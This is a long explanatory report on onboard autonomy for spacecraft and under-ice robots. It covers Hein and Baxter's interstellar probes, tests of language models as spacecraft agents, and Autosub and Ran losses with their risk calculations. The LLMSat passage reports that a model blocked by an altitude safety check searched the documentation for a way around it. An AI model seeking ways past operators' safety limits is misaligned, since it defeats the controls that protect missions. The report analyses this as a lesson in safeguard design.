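*Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious case, based on a workshop of mainly US engineers and scientists. It starts from NASA's exploration of Mars, which took 22 missions over several decades. Engineers used what they learned from early flybys and orbiters to design landers and then rovers. The flight to Mars takes six to eight months, but the flight to Saturn's moons takes about ten years. If 22 missions to Saturn each waited for the results of the one before, the flights alone would take about 220 years.

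Ono and colleagues therefore propose sending one adaptable craft to do the work of the whole series. It would begin with simple, low-risk tasks such as taking pictures from orbit. As it learned about its surroundings, it would form hypotheses, change its own configuration, and move on to driving, drilling or diving. They compare today's spacecraft to pandas, which depend on one kind of food, and their proposed craft to rats, which can live almost anywhere. In *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061*, Grande, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead expect exploration to follow its usual order of telescopes, flybys, orbiters, landers and sample return.

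Ono and colleagues list several surprises from past space missions. The asteroid Bennu turned out to be covered in rocks, so OSIRIS-REx could not safely touch down using laser navigation as planned. The Cassini probe discovered jets of water from Saturn's moon Enceladus, but its instruments could identify only small molecules. The InSight lander's heat probe could not dig to its planned depth in the Martian soil. Perseverance's first rock sample crumbled to powder.

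These cases show that spacecraft need to adapt, but not that they need to do so without human help. OSIRIS-REx stayed near Bennu for almost two years before it took its sample, which gave its team time to switch to navigation by pictures. When Perseverance's first attempt to collect a sample failed, its team tried another rock. Cassini needed a better instrument, which better judgement on board could not have provided.

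Ono and colleagues argue that a craft with reconfigurable antennas, instruments and limbs would have too many possible states for a ground team to manage over a slow and intermittent link. For an orbiter this is mainly a problem of cost, since the team could work through the options more slowly, but a flyby leaves little time for that. One of their proposed missions would fly past Neptune and its moon Triton, where Voyager 2 discovered geysers. A signal takes more than eight hours to travel to Neptune and back, so the craft would have to re-aim its instruments at a new geyser by itself. Software that recognises geysers could do that, just as Earth Observing-1's software recognised fresh lava. More general software would help if the craft found something that nobody had thought to program it to recognise.

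### Hein and Baxter's four probes

The case for general intelligence on board is strongest for missions to other stars, where a reply from Earth takes years. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of probe by what each would have to do.

| Probe | Mission | Abilities it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Carry out a scientific plan written before launch, in a system that telescopes have already studied | Recognise images and patterns, handle faults, make spare parts from stored designs |
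| Philosopher | Explore without a fixed plan | Form and test its own hypotheses, perhaps build smaller probes from local materials |
| Founder | Prepare a home for people, such as a space colony | Find and process materials, design structures and test them |
| Ambassador | Make contact with an extraterrestrial intelligence | Interpret an unknown language, hold a conversation, avoid endangering either side |

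Today's spacecraft stop and wait for orders when they encounter something new. Hein and Baxter argue that a probe at Alpha Centauri could not do this. Even an Explorer probe would have to manage its own maintenance, enter a complicated orbit around a double star, and decide which of several smaller probes sends data first.

They also claim that a narrowly trained system would score close to zero in surroundings unlike its training data. They use a measure of general intelligence that adds up how well an agent π does over many environments and goals:

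Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) V

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal g in that environment, and V is how well the agent can expect to do, from 0 to 1. If V is close to zero in every unfamiliar environment, the total for a wholly unfamiliar star system is close to zero too. This result depends on Hein and Baxter's assumption that V falls to zero outside the training data, which the formula does not establish.

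The measure is more useful for comparing a narrow probe with a general one. Suppose the narrow probe scores 0.9 in familiar situations and 0 in unfamiliar ones, while the general probe scores 0.6 in both. If a share u of situations is unfamiliar, the narrow probe averages 0.9(1 − u), so it does better when u is below one third. The case for a general probe therefore depends on how much of a mission will be unfamiliar. Gravity, light and the probe's own machinery will behave at Alpha Centauri as they do here, so a narrow probe's navigation, pointing and temperature control should work there, but its methods for interpreting the chemistry of an unknown planet may not.

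For the Philosopher, Hein and Baxter consider a *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will increase its expected reward. In principle, it could even change its goals. They note that nobody knows how to ensure that such a program would not take harmful actions. Nobody could correct it either, because of the same communication delay that makes a Philosopher attractive.

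They find a similar problem with the Ambassador, a probe that might meet a more advanced AI. They use Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, to argue that the probe could not in general prove that a more powerful program is safe. Humans trying to prove before launch that a very capable probe was safe would face much the same difficulty.

Hein and Baxter conclude that most of the missions would not need general intelligence, because good enough narrow systems could in principle do the required tasks. They name the Founder as a case that would need general abilities.

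### The weight of a human-level computer

Hein and Baxter also estimate the mass of a probe with a human-level computer. They assume that matching a human brain takes 10²⁰ calculations per second, and that computers of the 2050s will perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per second for each kilogram. The computer would then weigh 40 tonnes. They allow it 100 megawatts of power, so at one kilowatt per kilogram, the solar cells would weigh 100 tonnes and the radiators that remove the heat another 100. With 20 tonnes for everything else, the part of the probe that reaches the star would weigh 260 tonnes. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, had reached the same figures.

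Hein and Baxter's estimate of the power needed by present or near-future computers is very uncertain, ranging from 1 megawatt to 100 gigawatts. The cells and radiators would together weigh 2 tonnes at the lower figure and 200,000 tonnes at the higher. Hein and Baxter also assume that a computer needs as much computing power as a brain to work on a wide range of subjects. Much smaller computers have since run language models that can do so, though not always well. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Starcloud trained a small language model on a data-centre chip in orbit in 2025.

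Power is a more serious problem. Solar cells produce almost nothing between the stars, so Hein and Baxter would switch the computer off for the journey. The probe would then have no general intelligence during the decades of cruise, when a broken part could end the mission.

### What a visitor to Alpha Centauri would have to decide

Alpha Centauri is about 4.37 light-years away, so a probe there would receive an answer from Earth about 8.7 years after sending a question. The fastest proposed probes, Breakthrough Starshot's sails weighing a few grams, would take almost 22 years to get there and would fly past at a fifth of the speed of light. Even with an engine that wasted no energy, a 260-tonne probe would need about 4.8 × 10²⁰ joules to reach that speed, roughly three quarters of the energy humanity uses in a year.

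Engineers could update a flyby probe for most of the trip. The last useful command would have to leave Earth 4.4 years before the encounter, about 17.5 years after launch. A report sent t years after launch reaches Earth 1.2t years after launch, because the signal has to cover the distance the probe has travelled. The newest report engineers could use for that command would therefore have been sent 14.6 years after launch, when the probe was still 1.5 light-years from the star and more than seven years from the encounter.

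Live supervision of the encounter would be impossible, so the probe would have to handle it alone. At that speed it crosses the distance between Earth and the Sun in about 42 minutes, the distance between Earth and the Moon in 6.4 seconds, and the width of an Earth-sized planet in a fifth of a second. The probe would have few decisions to make, however, because it could not slow down, turn back or go into orbit. It could only choose where to point its instruments, how long to expose each picture, and which data to send home first.

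Narrow software can make those decisions. Deep Impact's small craft corrected its own aim at a comet in 2005. Lupu and colleagues uploaded labelled pictures to a small satellite in Earth orbit, which used them to train a small neural network to find the Moon in images from its heat camera. The satellite then used the network's output to turn towards the Moon. An interstellar flight would need faster and far more reliable software, but not software that can pursue new kinds of goals.

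A probe that slowed down and entered orbit would have far more choices, but it could also wait for instructions from Earth. Each exchange would take 8.7 years, so it could complete four in 40 years. It could map the planets as originally planned, send the results, and continue routine measurements while scientists worked out a new plan. The planets would still be there to study when the plan arrived. Waiting would lose working time, but a Philosopher probe that chose the wrong programme would lose time as well.

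The need for repairs is a better reason to put general intelligence on board. Engineers needed a few exchanges with Voyager 1 to repair its 2023 memory fault. Three such exchanges with a probe at Alpha Centauri would take 26 years, longer than the flight there at a fifth of light speed. A system that could read the probe's manuals, run experiments on its computers and write new code might save the mission. It would need very broad skills, but it would apply them to one machine, which engineers could describe in detail before launch.

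### Language models as spacecraft agents

Engineers have begun to test whether language models can provide such breadth. When they started, *system-level autonomy*, which coordinates many parts of a spacecraft, had a short history. *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* (2024) describes several narrower successes but no spacecraft that had handled all its own operations for long periods in deep space.

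An early test was *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Toronto that connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to a simulated spacecraft orbiting Enceladus in the video game *Kerbal Space Program*. The model received its missions in plain English and could issue commands to change the orbit, set alarms and take measurements. It attempted three missions, five times each.

In the simplest mission, the model had to measure a temperature from an altitude below 100 kilometres, and it succeeded in four of five attempts. In the failed attempt, it lowered only one end of its orbit and then took the measurement at the other end, at 147 kilometres, although the data it had included the altitude. A second mission required two measurements from different orbits, and the model succeeded twice. In one failed attempt, the craft left Enceladus altogether.

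The last mission was to collect ice from the surface and return it to Earth, which was impossible because the craft's software had no command to land. The model passed if it recognised this and explained the problem before using any fuel, which it did three times out of five. A safety check blocked every manoeuvre that would have taken the craft below 50 kilometres, so the model searched the documentation for another way down and found none.

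Maranto concluded that the model's planning got worse as missions became more complex, but five attempts per mission are weak evidence for that. If the first two missions had been equally hard, the easier-looking one would still have come out at least this far ahead by chance about one time in four. GPT-4's successors are also much better at long tasks. The way the model failed is more informative than the percentages, because in several runs it had the right information and commands but still took the wrong step.

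*ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) describes what appears to be the first language model to supervise a control system in orbit. The experiment ran in September 2025 on a computer outside the International Space Station. A controller that had learned by trial and error kept the processor busy without letting it overheat, by changing the speed of its cores or switching them off. The language model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, read summaries of the controller's performance and recommended one setting, which determined how much the controller should experiment instead of repeating what had worked before.

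The model shared a single processor core with the rest of the system and took between 40 seconds and about ten minutes to reply. In a laboratory on Earth, where the temperature changed slowly, the delay did not matter. The number of times the processor exceeded its temperature limit in 24 hours fell from 89 to 51.

The station goes around Earth every 90 minutes, with about 45 minutes in sunlight and 45 in shadow. Mousist first had the model review performance every 15 minutes. Its advice often arrived after conditions had changed, and the advice was sometimes to experiment when the controller should have been cautious. Violations rose from 66 without the model to 82 with it, though results varied so much between runs that the increase could be chance. Mousist then had the model review a full 90-minute orbit at a time. The next orbit was usually much like the last, so the advice was still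 useful when it arrived. Violations fell to 22, and the processor did more work.

The delay became harmless only because the surroundings repeated. A spacecraft flying past a comet has no earlier pass to learn from. It is also unclear how much the model's general knowledge contributed. Mousist's instructions to the model already defined levels of performance and specified the range of the setting that suited most of them, so a few lines of ordinary code might have given similar advice. The experiment compared the model with the controller's own automatic adjustment, but not with such code.

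The ten-scenario test by de Curtò and colleagues used three much larger models, which scored 80, 60 and 50 percent. With only ten scenarios, a score of 80 percent is compatible with a true accuracy from about 44 to 97 percent. The models ran on a cloud service on Earth, so their two-second replies don't show how fast they would run on a spacecraft.

The models' reported confidence averaged 0.84 for correct answers and 0.82 for wrong ones, so a spacecraft could not use it to decide when to ignore the model and enter a safe state. De Curtò and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote among models instead. But a vote would have failed in one scenario, where two of the three models gave the same wrong answer with 0.92 confidence. Their answer was to correct the drifting clocks of a swarm of tiny satellites near Jupiter, although the correction would have taken eight minutes and lost more science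 than the drift.

More recent work puts models in charge of faster decisions and longer tasks. In *GUIDE* (2026), a model chooses the control action at every step. In one call it reasons within a fixed length limit, guided by a list of rules improved over earlier runs, and in another it turns the result into a command in a permitted format. *AstroMemBench* (November 2026) uses 2,240 test cases from planetary, orbital and deep-space work to test whether such agents can use what they remember from earlier in a mission. It emphasises safety checks and resuming tasks correctly after a fault.

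### Computers on spacecraft

Any model on board also has to fit the craft's computer. Perseverance's main computer runs at 200 megahertz and has 256 megabytes of memory, according to Lupu and colleagues. At 4 bits per parameter, the precision Mousist used, ASTREA's small model needs about 0.77 gigabytes, three times the rover's memory. The best model in the ten-scenario test has 70 billion parameters and would need 35 gigabytes, about 140 times what the rover has.

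The rover's computer is slow because its designers built it to survive radiation. High-energy particles can change stored data or damage circuits, and chips that resist them tend to be years behind ordinary ones. To improve reliability, some radiation-resistant processors also leave out features that make ordinary chips fast (Lin, Wang and colleagues, *Satellite Intelligence*, 2026). Commercial chips can fly too, as the smartphone processor in the helicopter that accompanied Perseverance did, but they need repeated calculations or duplicate hardware to catch errors, which offsets some of their speed advantage.

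Memory is already less of a limit near Earth, where Lin and colleagues report 8 to 32 gigabytes on satellites with graphics processors. Power is harder to provide. A small satellite can usually spare 10 to 50 watts for its computers and recharge its batteries from the Sun on every orbit. Sunlight at Saturn is about a hundred times weaker than at Earth. The buoys that de Curtò and colleagues designed for a sea on Titan would have 13.5 watts from a nuclear source, and the scientific work would use 7.5 of them. The remaining 6 watts could not run even the smallest of those computers continuously.

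A low-power computer can run a language model, but slowly. In *SAT-Edge-Agent*, He and Xu (2026) tested an agent on a small commercial board with 31 gigabytes of memory. The agent called a program that finds aircraft in satellite pictures, then wrote a summary. It completed all 20 attempts with a single picture, taking about 29 seconds each, of which the aircraft-finding program used less than one. He and Xu did not test the system in space conditions. A 29-second delay would be far too long for a landing but short enough for choosing a rock to study.

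Designers cannot replace the computer after launch, so a probe that takes ten years to reach Saturn arrives with a computer at least ten years old. They can still send new software, but at 2 kilobits per second, uploading a model as small as ASTREA's would take 36 days of unbroken contact. Hein and Baxter describe a "waiting paradox" for interstellar probes, in which it may always seem better to delay the launch as long as computers keep getting lighter for the same performance.

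These limits apply to the computers that have flown so far, and they are loosening. Mission planners who valued onboard reasoning enough could leave out an instrument to make room for a commercial processor with more shielding and a larger power source. The extra computing power would let the spacecraft run a larger model, but it would not be evidence that the model's decisions were safe.

### Models that propose and software that authorises

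Several recent designs let a general model propose actions and conventional software decide whether to allow them. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) applies this idea to spacecraft that approach one another. A language model, which never controls the engines directly, turns an instruction in ordinary English into a partly completed form. Planning software fills in the missing steps and positions. An optimiser then calculates a path that obeys the laws of orbital motion and stays within limits on time, fuel and distance from obstacles.

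*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) reports that a model with 9 billion parameters interpreted 75 of 100 test instructions exactly. When the software that verified the forms returned errors to the model, two rounds of correction raised that number to 88, and five rounds did no better. Some remaining errors could pass the check because the form was valid but had the wrong meaning. If a model read "stay 50 metres away" as 500 metres, for example, the optimiser would correctly calculate a path for the wrong distance.

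Another design in the same review gives each skill an *action contract*, which specifies the conditions for starting it, its goal and its safety limits. A Europa lander's contract for digging might require a calibrated arm, a stable position, and enough energy left to send the results. The language model could request a dig at any site, but the arm would move only if the request satisfied the contract.

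In LLMSat, such a barrier, an altitude check, stopped the model from lowering its orbit too far, even when the model looked for a way around it. The check could not stop the model from measuring the temperature at the wrong height, because that was a permitted action. A barrier that prevents dangerous mistakes but allows wasteful ones may be acceptable on a mission where a wasted measurement means losing an hour, but less so during a single pass of Neptune.

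These barriers would be hardest to write for the places where breadth seems most useful. Engineers cannot set a safe slope for ground of unknown strength, but they can set limits on the craft itself, such as its maximum tilt, the maximum force of its arm and its minimum energy reserve. Those limits depend on the craft's design, so they remain valid on an unfamiliar world. When the software refuses a proposal, a lander can stay still. During a flyby, the craft can continue with the observations that people planned before the encounter, and the model may only suggest replacing one of them.

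Engineers can also use a general model on Earth and send only its finished work to the craft, as they did with Perseverance's AI-planned drives. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), a language model designs controllers for spacecraft and tests them in simulation, but never commands a vehicle. The system repeats the tests with different random starting values and removes the model's changes one at a time to check whether each change helped. A team could keep doing this throughout a ten-year cruise and upload the best controller before arrival.

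This would cover many of the surprises that Ono and colleagues list, as long as the craft could wait for the new software. A craft that could not wait would have to detect that it lacked a skill, create one and use it safely. The designs with action contracts had not demonstrated that sequence by October 2026.

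## Under-ice and deep-ocean vehicles and how they were lost

Operators have less contact with a robot submarine 50 kilometres inside the cavity under an Antarctic ice shelf, the floating edge of an ice sheet, than engineers have with Voyager 1, although the submarine is much closer. In *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'* (Fazackerley, 2005), Ken Collins, the scientific coordinator of the British programme Autosub Under Ice, said that engineers can send commands to a craft landing on one of Saturn's moons but have no such contact under sea water.

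Most robots that work under ice and in the deep ocean are *autonomous underwater vehicles*, or AUVs, which have no cable and no pilot. They carry their own batteries, follow a program and return to the ship with their measurements.

### Why the link fails

Salt water conducts electricity, so it drains the energy of a radio wave. The wave's strength falls to 37 percent over a distance of about

δ ≈ 503 / √(σf) metres

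where σ is the water's conductivity (about 3 siemens per metre in cold sea water) and f is the frequency in hertz. At 10,000 hertz, δ is 2.9 metres, so 100 metres of water weakens the signal by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Satellite navigation uses far higher frequencies, which disappear within a few centimetres. Navies have reached submarines with frequencies below 100 hertz, but the transmitters needed antennas tens of kilometres long and took minutes to send a few letters. A small vehicle could not carry such a transmitter to reply.

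Sound travels much farther underwater than radio or light. But water absorbs high-pitched sound quickly, so a long-range signal must use low frequencies, which carry little data. As a rule of thumb, the range in kilometres multiplied by the data rate in kilobits per second rarely exceeds 40. At 50 kilometres that allows 0.8 kilobits per second, so a one-megabyte picture would take almost three hours to send. Echoes from the ice and the seabed reduce the real rate further.

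The delay from the speed of sound is a smaller problem. A signal would take 67 seconds to travel 50 kilometres and back, and a vehicle moving at 1.7 metres per second would travel about 113 metres in that time. A person could often send a command to turn back early enough, if the signal got through, but would not know when to send it.

Over shorter distances, a cable can let people supervise a vehicle under ice in real time, though this is expensive. UNOLS, the body that coordinates American research ships, describes a vehicle called Nereid UI whose thin fibre-optic tether gives pilots live pictures and control up to about 20 kilometres from the ship. Beyond that range, no practical link yet carries enough information for a person to supervise.

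### What the software does on its own

Britain's Autosub2, a 3.6-tonne vehicle nearly 7 metres long, worked under the Fimbul Ice Shelf in East Antarctica in February 2005. *JR097 Cruise Report* (Nicholls, 2005) records its missions in detail.

Each mission followed a script that listed positions, with a depth or a height above the seabed for each stretch. On February 13 the vehicle dived in open water and circled a starting point while the team checked its sensors by sound. The team then sent the start command. Autosub2 travelled about 25 kilometres in at 150 metres above the seabed, turned round, and came back higher up so that its sonar could scan the ice. The script ended at a recovery point farther from the ice than the start, to allow for navigation errors.

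Without satellite navigation, the vehicle estimated its position by *dead reckoning*. It measured its speed over the seabed with sonar and its heading with gyroscopes, and added up the distance travelled in each direction. Measurement errors also accumulated, and by the end of that mission the estimate was off by 400 metres, or 0.8 percent of the distance travelled. The team had expected 0.2 percent.

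A few rules could override the script. Autosub2 had to keep a minimum distance from the ice above it, even if this meant leaving its planned height. It also began collision avoidance if its forward sonar detected an object less than 100 metres away and getting closer, or if the gap between ice and seabed shrank below 50 metres. The software did not need to identify the obstacle. The vehicle would go back 1 kilometre along its route and try again on a line up to 500 metres to one side, with wider safety margins.

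*Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* (Pebody, 2008) describes how Autosub2 met a deep ridge of ice off Greenland on August 22, 2004, while returning from a 144-kilometre mission under sea ice. The ridge had drifted across its route, and the vehicle's collision avoidance system got it past on the third attempt. Sea ice had also covered the planned recovery point, so the team guided the vehicle to the ship with a homing signal, which it could follow from up to 15 kilometres away.

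### When floating up is not safe

Most AUVs are slightly lighter than the water they displace, and Autosub2 had 8 to 12 kilograms of spare buoyancy. If the propeller stops, the vehicle floats to the surface without any software having to diagnose the fault, and there its radio works and a ship can collect it.

A time limit proved useful during a test mission on February 11, 2005. Someone had loaded the wrong version of the script, and Autosub2 headed off in the wrong direction as soon as it dived. The time limit ended the mission, and the vehicle surfaced an hour later.

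Under an ice shelf, a vehicle that responds to a fault by floating upward gets pinned against ice hundreds of metres thick. Safe mode helps a distant spacecraft such as Voyager 1 because it can still receive instructions by radio. A vehicle under the ice has no such link, and its batteries will run down. Rescuers could in principle drill down to it, but *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembanis, 2008) puts the chance of recovery from under an ice shelf at "almost zero".

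A survey of eight experts shows how much a vehicle's surroundings affect its risk of loss. The experts judged how likely each of 63 past faults in one vehicle was to cause its loss. The median probability was 1.8 percent in open water, 8.8 percent under sea ice and 17 percent under an ice shelf.

A better rule is that a damaged vehicle should try to get home if its chance of getting there by itself is greater than the chance that people can rescue it where it floats up. In open water rescue is almost certain, so floating up is usually right. Under an ice shelf rescue is almost impossible, so even a vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of getting home should try.

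Simple machines can also keep working without supervision. In December 2025, Australian oceanographers reported that a drifting measurement float had spent eight months under the Denman and Shackleton ice shelves. When it rose and hit the ice, it sank again and continued its routine. It transmitted its data after currents had carried it out from under the ice.

### Four losses

| Vehicle | What it had achieved | Last dive | Contact during that dive |
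|---|---|---|---|
| Autosub2 (Britain) | First sonar images of the underside of an ice shelf | Fimbul Ice Shelf, February 16, 2005 | No cable; tracking by sound for 3 kilometres, then only a beacon |
| ABE (United States) | 221 research dives, many in search of hot springs on the seabed | Off Chile, March 5, 2010 | No cable; the ship followed it by sound |
| Nereus (United States) | Reached 10,902 metres in the Mariana Trench in 2009 | Kermadec Trench, near New Zealand, May 10, 2014 | Fibre-optic cable, with pilots in control |
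| Ran (Sweden) | First measurements under Thwaites Glacier in 2019 | Dotson Ice Shelf, January 2024 | None under the ice |

Autosub2 disappeared on its second mission under the Fimbul shelf. Before sending the start command, the team noticed that a steering fin was at a larger angle than expected, asked for a second reading, and found it normal. Tracking ended 40 minutes after the start, when the vehicle was 3 kilometres away and 2 kilometres under the ice. The ship then left to do other work, which was normal once the vehicle was out of telemetry range.

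When the ship returned six hours after the mission started, the emergency beacon was chirping once a minute instead of every ten minutes, which meant Autosub2 had probably aborted its mission. The team located the vehicle by timing the chirps from three positions. It was 17.5 kilometres from its starting point, less than 200 metres from its planned track, and not moving. Five days later it was in the same place, and the team could hear the beacon clearly from 26 kilometres away.

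*Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) could not identify the cause of the loss because nobody could examine the vehicle. The inquiry judged an abort command, whether mistaken or justified, as likely as a loss of power. It put the probability that the fault arose in manufacture or assembly at 52 percent, in maintenance at 25 percent and in design at 14 percent. It recommended particular care with electrical connectors and criticised the team for having no formal risk assessment procedure.

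The deep-sea losses had a different cause. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's Autonomous Benthic Explorer (ABE) had just reached the seabed about 3,000 metres down when its signals stopped. Its engineers suspected that one of the hollow glass spheres that kept it buoyant had imploded and wrecked the rest. Nereus, from the same institution, was about 9,900 metres down and seven hours into a nine-hour dive when its pilots lost contact. Pieces later floated to the surface. A ceramic sphere had probably imploded under almost 1,000 times normal air pressure.

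Nereus had the live supervision that vehicles under the ice lack, but this did not save it. An implosion happens within milliseconds, so its operators would have been too slow even if they had noticed a warning. ABE had open water above it, but it could not float up without intact floats.

The University of Gothenburg used Ran for six years. In 2022 it travelled over 1,000 kilometres under the Dotson Ice Shelf in 27 days, according to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*, and made the first detailed maps of a glacier's underside. The National Oceanography Centre (2024) reported that Ran worked for more than 24 hours at a time without communication and had completed over 40 missions under ice. The team returned to Dotson in January 2024 and had repeated only one of the earlier dives when Ran failed to appear at its meeting point. Searches by sound, helicopter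 and drone found nothing, according to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, a research programme that used Ran's data, and the cause of the failure is unknown.

The replacement, Ran II, is due in the winter of 2026/27. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, a donation and insurance money are paying for it, and it will have "more robust decision support for emergencies" and better navigation.

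### Putting a number on the risk

Britain's National Oceanography Centre replaced Autosub2 with Autosub3, which scientists wanted to send under Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica. By 2008 only two AUVs had gone under an ice shelf, and both were lost, one on its first mission and Autosub2 on its second. Because this record offered little guidance, Brito and colleagues used faults that had occurred in safer waters to estimate the risk.

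They began with 63 faults from 28 earlier missions. For each one, outside experts estimated the probability that it would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, near a coast, under sea ice or under an ice shelf. The experts also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5, and the analysts used these ratings as weights:

P = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here pᵢ is one expert's estimate and wᵢ is that expert's confidence. In one fault, the vehicle lost its homing signal and headed off in an uncontrolled direction until the team stopped it with a sound signal. For the same fault under an ice shelf, the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 90 percent, with a weighted average a little under 50 percent. The weighted average for open water was about 2 percent.

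The analysts then combined the faults with the distances at which they had occurred. The probability that the vehicle survives to a distance r is a product over all the faults that happened earlier:

S(r) = Π (1 − Pᵢ/nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of missions still running at the distance of fault i. A fault with a 50 percent chance of causing a loss, at a distance that 20 missions reached, lowers the survival probability by 2.5 percent.

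Finally, they fitted a smooth curve to the results. Most of the risk came early in a mission, because many faults appear soon after a vehicle starts. The team could therefore reduce this risk by running the vehicle in open water for a *monitoring distance* before sending it under the ice. They could recover and repair it if a fault appeared.

The centre's director, as the vehicle's "responsible owner", had to state in advance what chance of loss was acceptable, based on the costs of the vehicle, its operation and its replacement. The director accepted 10 percent for the shortest set of missions and 20 percent for a fuller set, with three 60-kilometre and three 120-kilometre missions under the ice shelf. The first estimate for the fuller set was between 57 and 90 percent. Redesigning a faulty actuator and adding a monitoring distance of 43 kilometres reduced the estimate to the 20 percent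 limit.

That agreement is weaker than it looks, because the experts fell into an optimistic and a pessimistic group and the calculation that met the director's limit used only the optimistic one. For ice shelves, that group was two of the eight experts. The calculation also assumed that the vehicle would first complete ten more short missions without a fault.

### A collision and a decision

Autosub3 completed three missions under Pine Island Glacier in January 2009. On the fourth, it was following the underside of the ice when it rose into a crevasse and hit the side, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Visit to the Pine Island Glacier*. Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, report that collision avoidance had failed and that the software ended the mission 55 kilometres inside the ice front. The vehicle steered back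 to its meeting point in open water with a damaged nose. McPhail, Furlong and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV*, write that a serious technical failure that far under the ice would have left no hope of recovery.

The mission had discovered a seabed ridge about 300 metres high, which affects how warm water reaches the glacier. The scientists asked for two more missions to map it, each travelling about 100 kilometres under the ice. The team could easily repair the vehicle, but had to decide whether to risk it again.

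Three of the centre's own experts put the chance that such a collision would cause a loss at 58 percent. Brito and Griffiths added this to the record and fitted a new survival curve:

S(x) = exp(−(x/3055)^0.5716)

with x in kilometres. Because the exponent 0.5716 is less than 1, each additional kilometre is less risky than the one before. The chance of losing a vehicle by distance x, once it has survived to distance y, is 1 − S(x)/S(y). With x = 100 and a monitoring distance of y = 48, the survival probabilities are 0.868 and 0.911, and the chance of loss is 4.7 percent. For two missions it is 1 − 0.953², or about 9 percent. These match the published figures of roughly 5 and 9 percent.

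However, this sum counts the 48 monitored kilometres as part of the 100. The method requires the vehicle to cover them before it goes under the ice, in water where it can be recovered, so the mission should end at x = 148. The chance of loss is then about 8 percent for one mission and 15 percent for both. That is below the 20 percent the director had accepted for the whole campaign, but well above the 9 percent in the assessment that preceded the decision.

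The director authorised the missions. After a 27-kilometre test, Autosub3 travelled 157 and 167 kilometres on two missions and returned from both. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Exploration beneath Pine Island Glacier using AUTOSUB3* gives the campaign's total as 510 kilometres and 94 hours under the ice. The safe returns do not show which risk estimate was right, since a vehicle would usually survive under either.

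### Accepting the loss

Before the vehicle goes under the ice, its owner accepts a stated chance of losing it, instead of supervising it during the mission. People still check the vehicle before it leaves and study its records afterwards.

A risk that operators accept on each mission makes losing the vehicle likely over many missions. With a 5 percent risk of loss per mission, a vehicle would have only a 13 percent chance of completing 40 missions. Ran did better than that before it vanished, and its operators had expected they might lose it. Anna Wåhlin, the oceanographer who led the expedition, called the loss "a better end than it gathering dust in a garage".

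Owners can accept such odds because nobody is on board and a failure harms almost no one else. They also know what a loss would cost. Autosub2 cost £1.5 million, and its owners did not insure it because the premium would have exceeded the cost of building another. Scientists lose the data on board and perhaps years of work while they wait for a replacement, but the institution that takes the risk also bears most of the loss.

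### What broader reasoning could have changed

If the spheres on ABE and Nereus imploded, as their engineers thought, better judgement on board could not have saved either vehicle. It could have saved Autosub2 only if an abort command caused the loss and the vehicle could still move. The inquiry gave the abort explanation an even chance. Even if that explanation is right, a fixed rule to turn back under ice instead of floating up might have been enough. If a failed connector had cut off the motor, no program could have restarted it.

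The inquiry attributed 77 percent of its estimate of the cause to manufacture, assembly and maintenance. This suggests that better checks on deck would have been cheaper than better decisions under the ice, and probably more effective. The Autosub3 team followed this approach when it redesigned the actuator.

Ran is the most plausible exception, but only because the cause of its loss is unknown. If it became trapped in the rough underside of the ice, software that could build a map from sonar, record the way in and try several ways out might have freed it. Such software would not have helped if the battery failed. The emergency decision support planned for Ran II implies that its owners see room for improvement. A program for escaping from ice cavities would need information about ice, water and its own vehicle, but not a wide range of goals.

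Broader reasoning might help more with the science. After Autosub3 found the ridge, people planned new routes while the vehicle was on deck between missions, which took ship time but little else. That will be harder with vehicles that stay under the ice for longer. McPhail describes Autosub Long Range, a slower vehicle that went 25 kilometres under the Ronne Ice Shelf on a 24-hour mission, and a newer version that carries more energy for long polar journeys. If such a vehicle found a ridge with weeks of its mission left, waiting for people to change the plan could waste most of that time. Software could choose a new route to map the ridge, within limits the team had set before the dive on distance, battery charge and clearance from the ice.

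## The DARPA Subterranean Challenge and robots in disaster sites

A vehicle under an ice shelf is usually out of contact until it comes out. A robot in a mine or a collapsed building loses radio contact after a few bends because rock and concrete absorb the signal, but it can often regain contact by going back towards the entrance. People can therefore supervise it part of the time. The best-documented test of this part-time supervision is the Subterranean Challenge, a competition that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2018 to 2021.

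### Rules and results

In DARPA's rescue scenario, robots had to show a small team what lay ahead before it entered a collapsed mine, an underground city structure after an earthquake, or a cave with injured people inside. The first event took place in a research mine in Pittsburgh in August 2019, and the second in an unfinished nuclear power plant in Washington State in February 2020. DARPA held the cave event only in simulation because of the pandemic. The final, in September 2021, combined all three kinds of terrain in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky.

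Each team in the final had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including heated mannequins that represented survivors, backpacks, phones and pockets of gas. It scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within 5 metres. It could submit only 45 reports, which limited guessing. Once the robots were on the course, only one person, the *human supervisor*, could communicate with them. The course had smoke machines and obstacles that closed a passage after a robot went through.

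Eight teams competed with physical robots, and DARPA (2021) published the scores:

| Team | Main members | Points | Ground robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | ETH Zurich, University of Nevada, Norwegian University of Science and Technology | 23 | Four-legged, one wheeled |
| CSIRO Data61 | Australia's national science agency | 23 | Four-legged, tracked |
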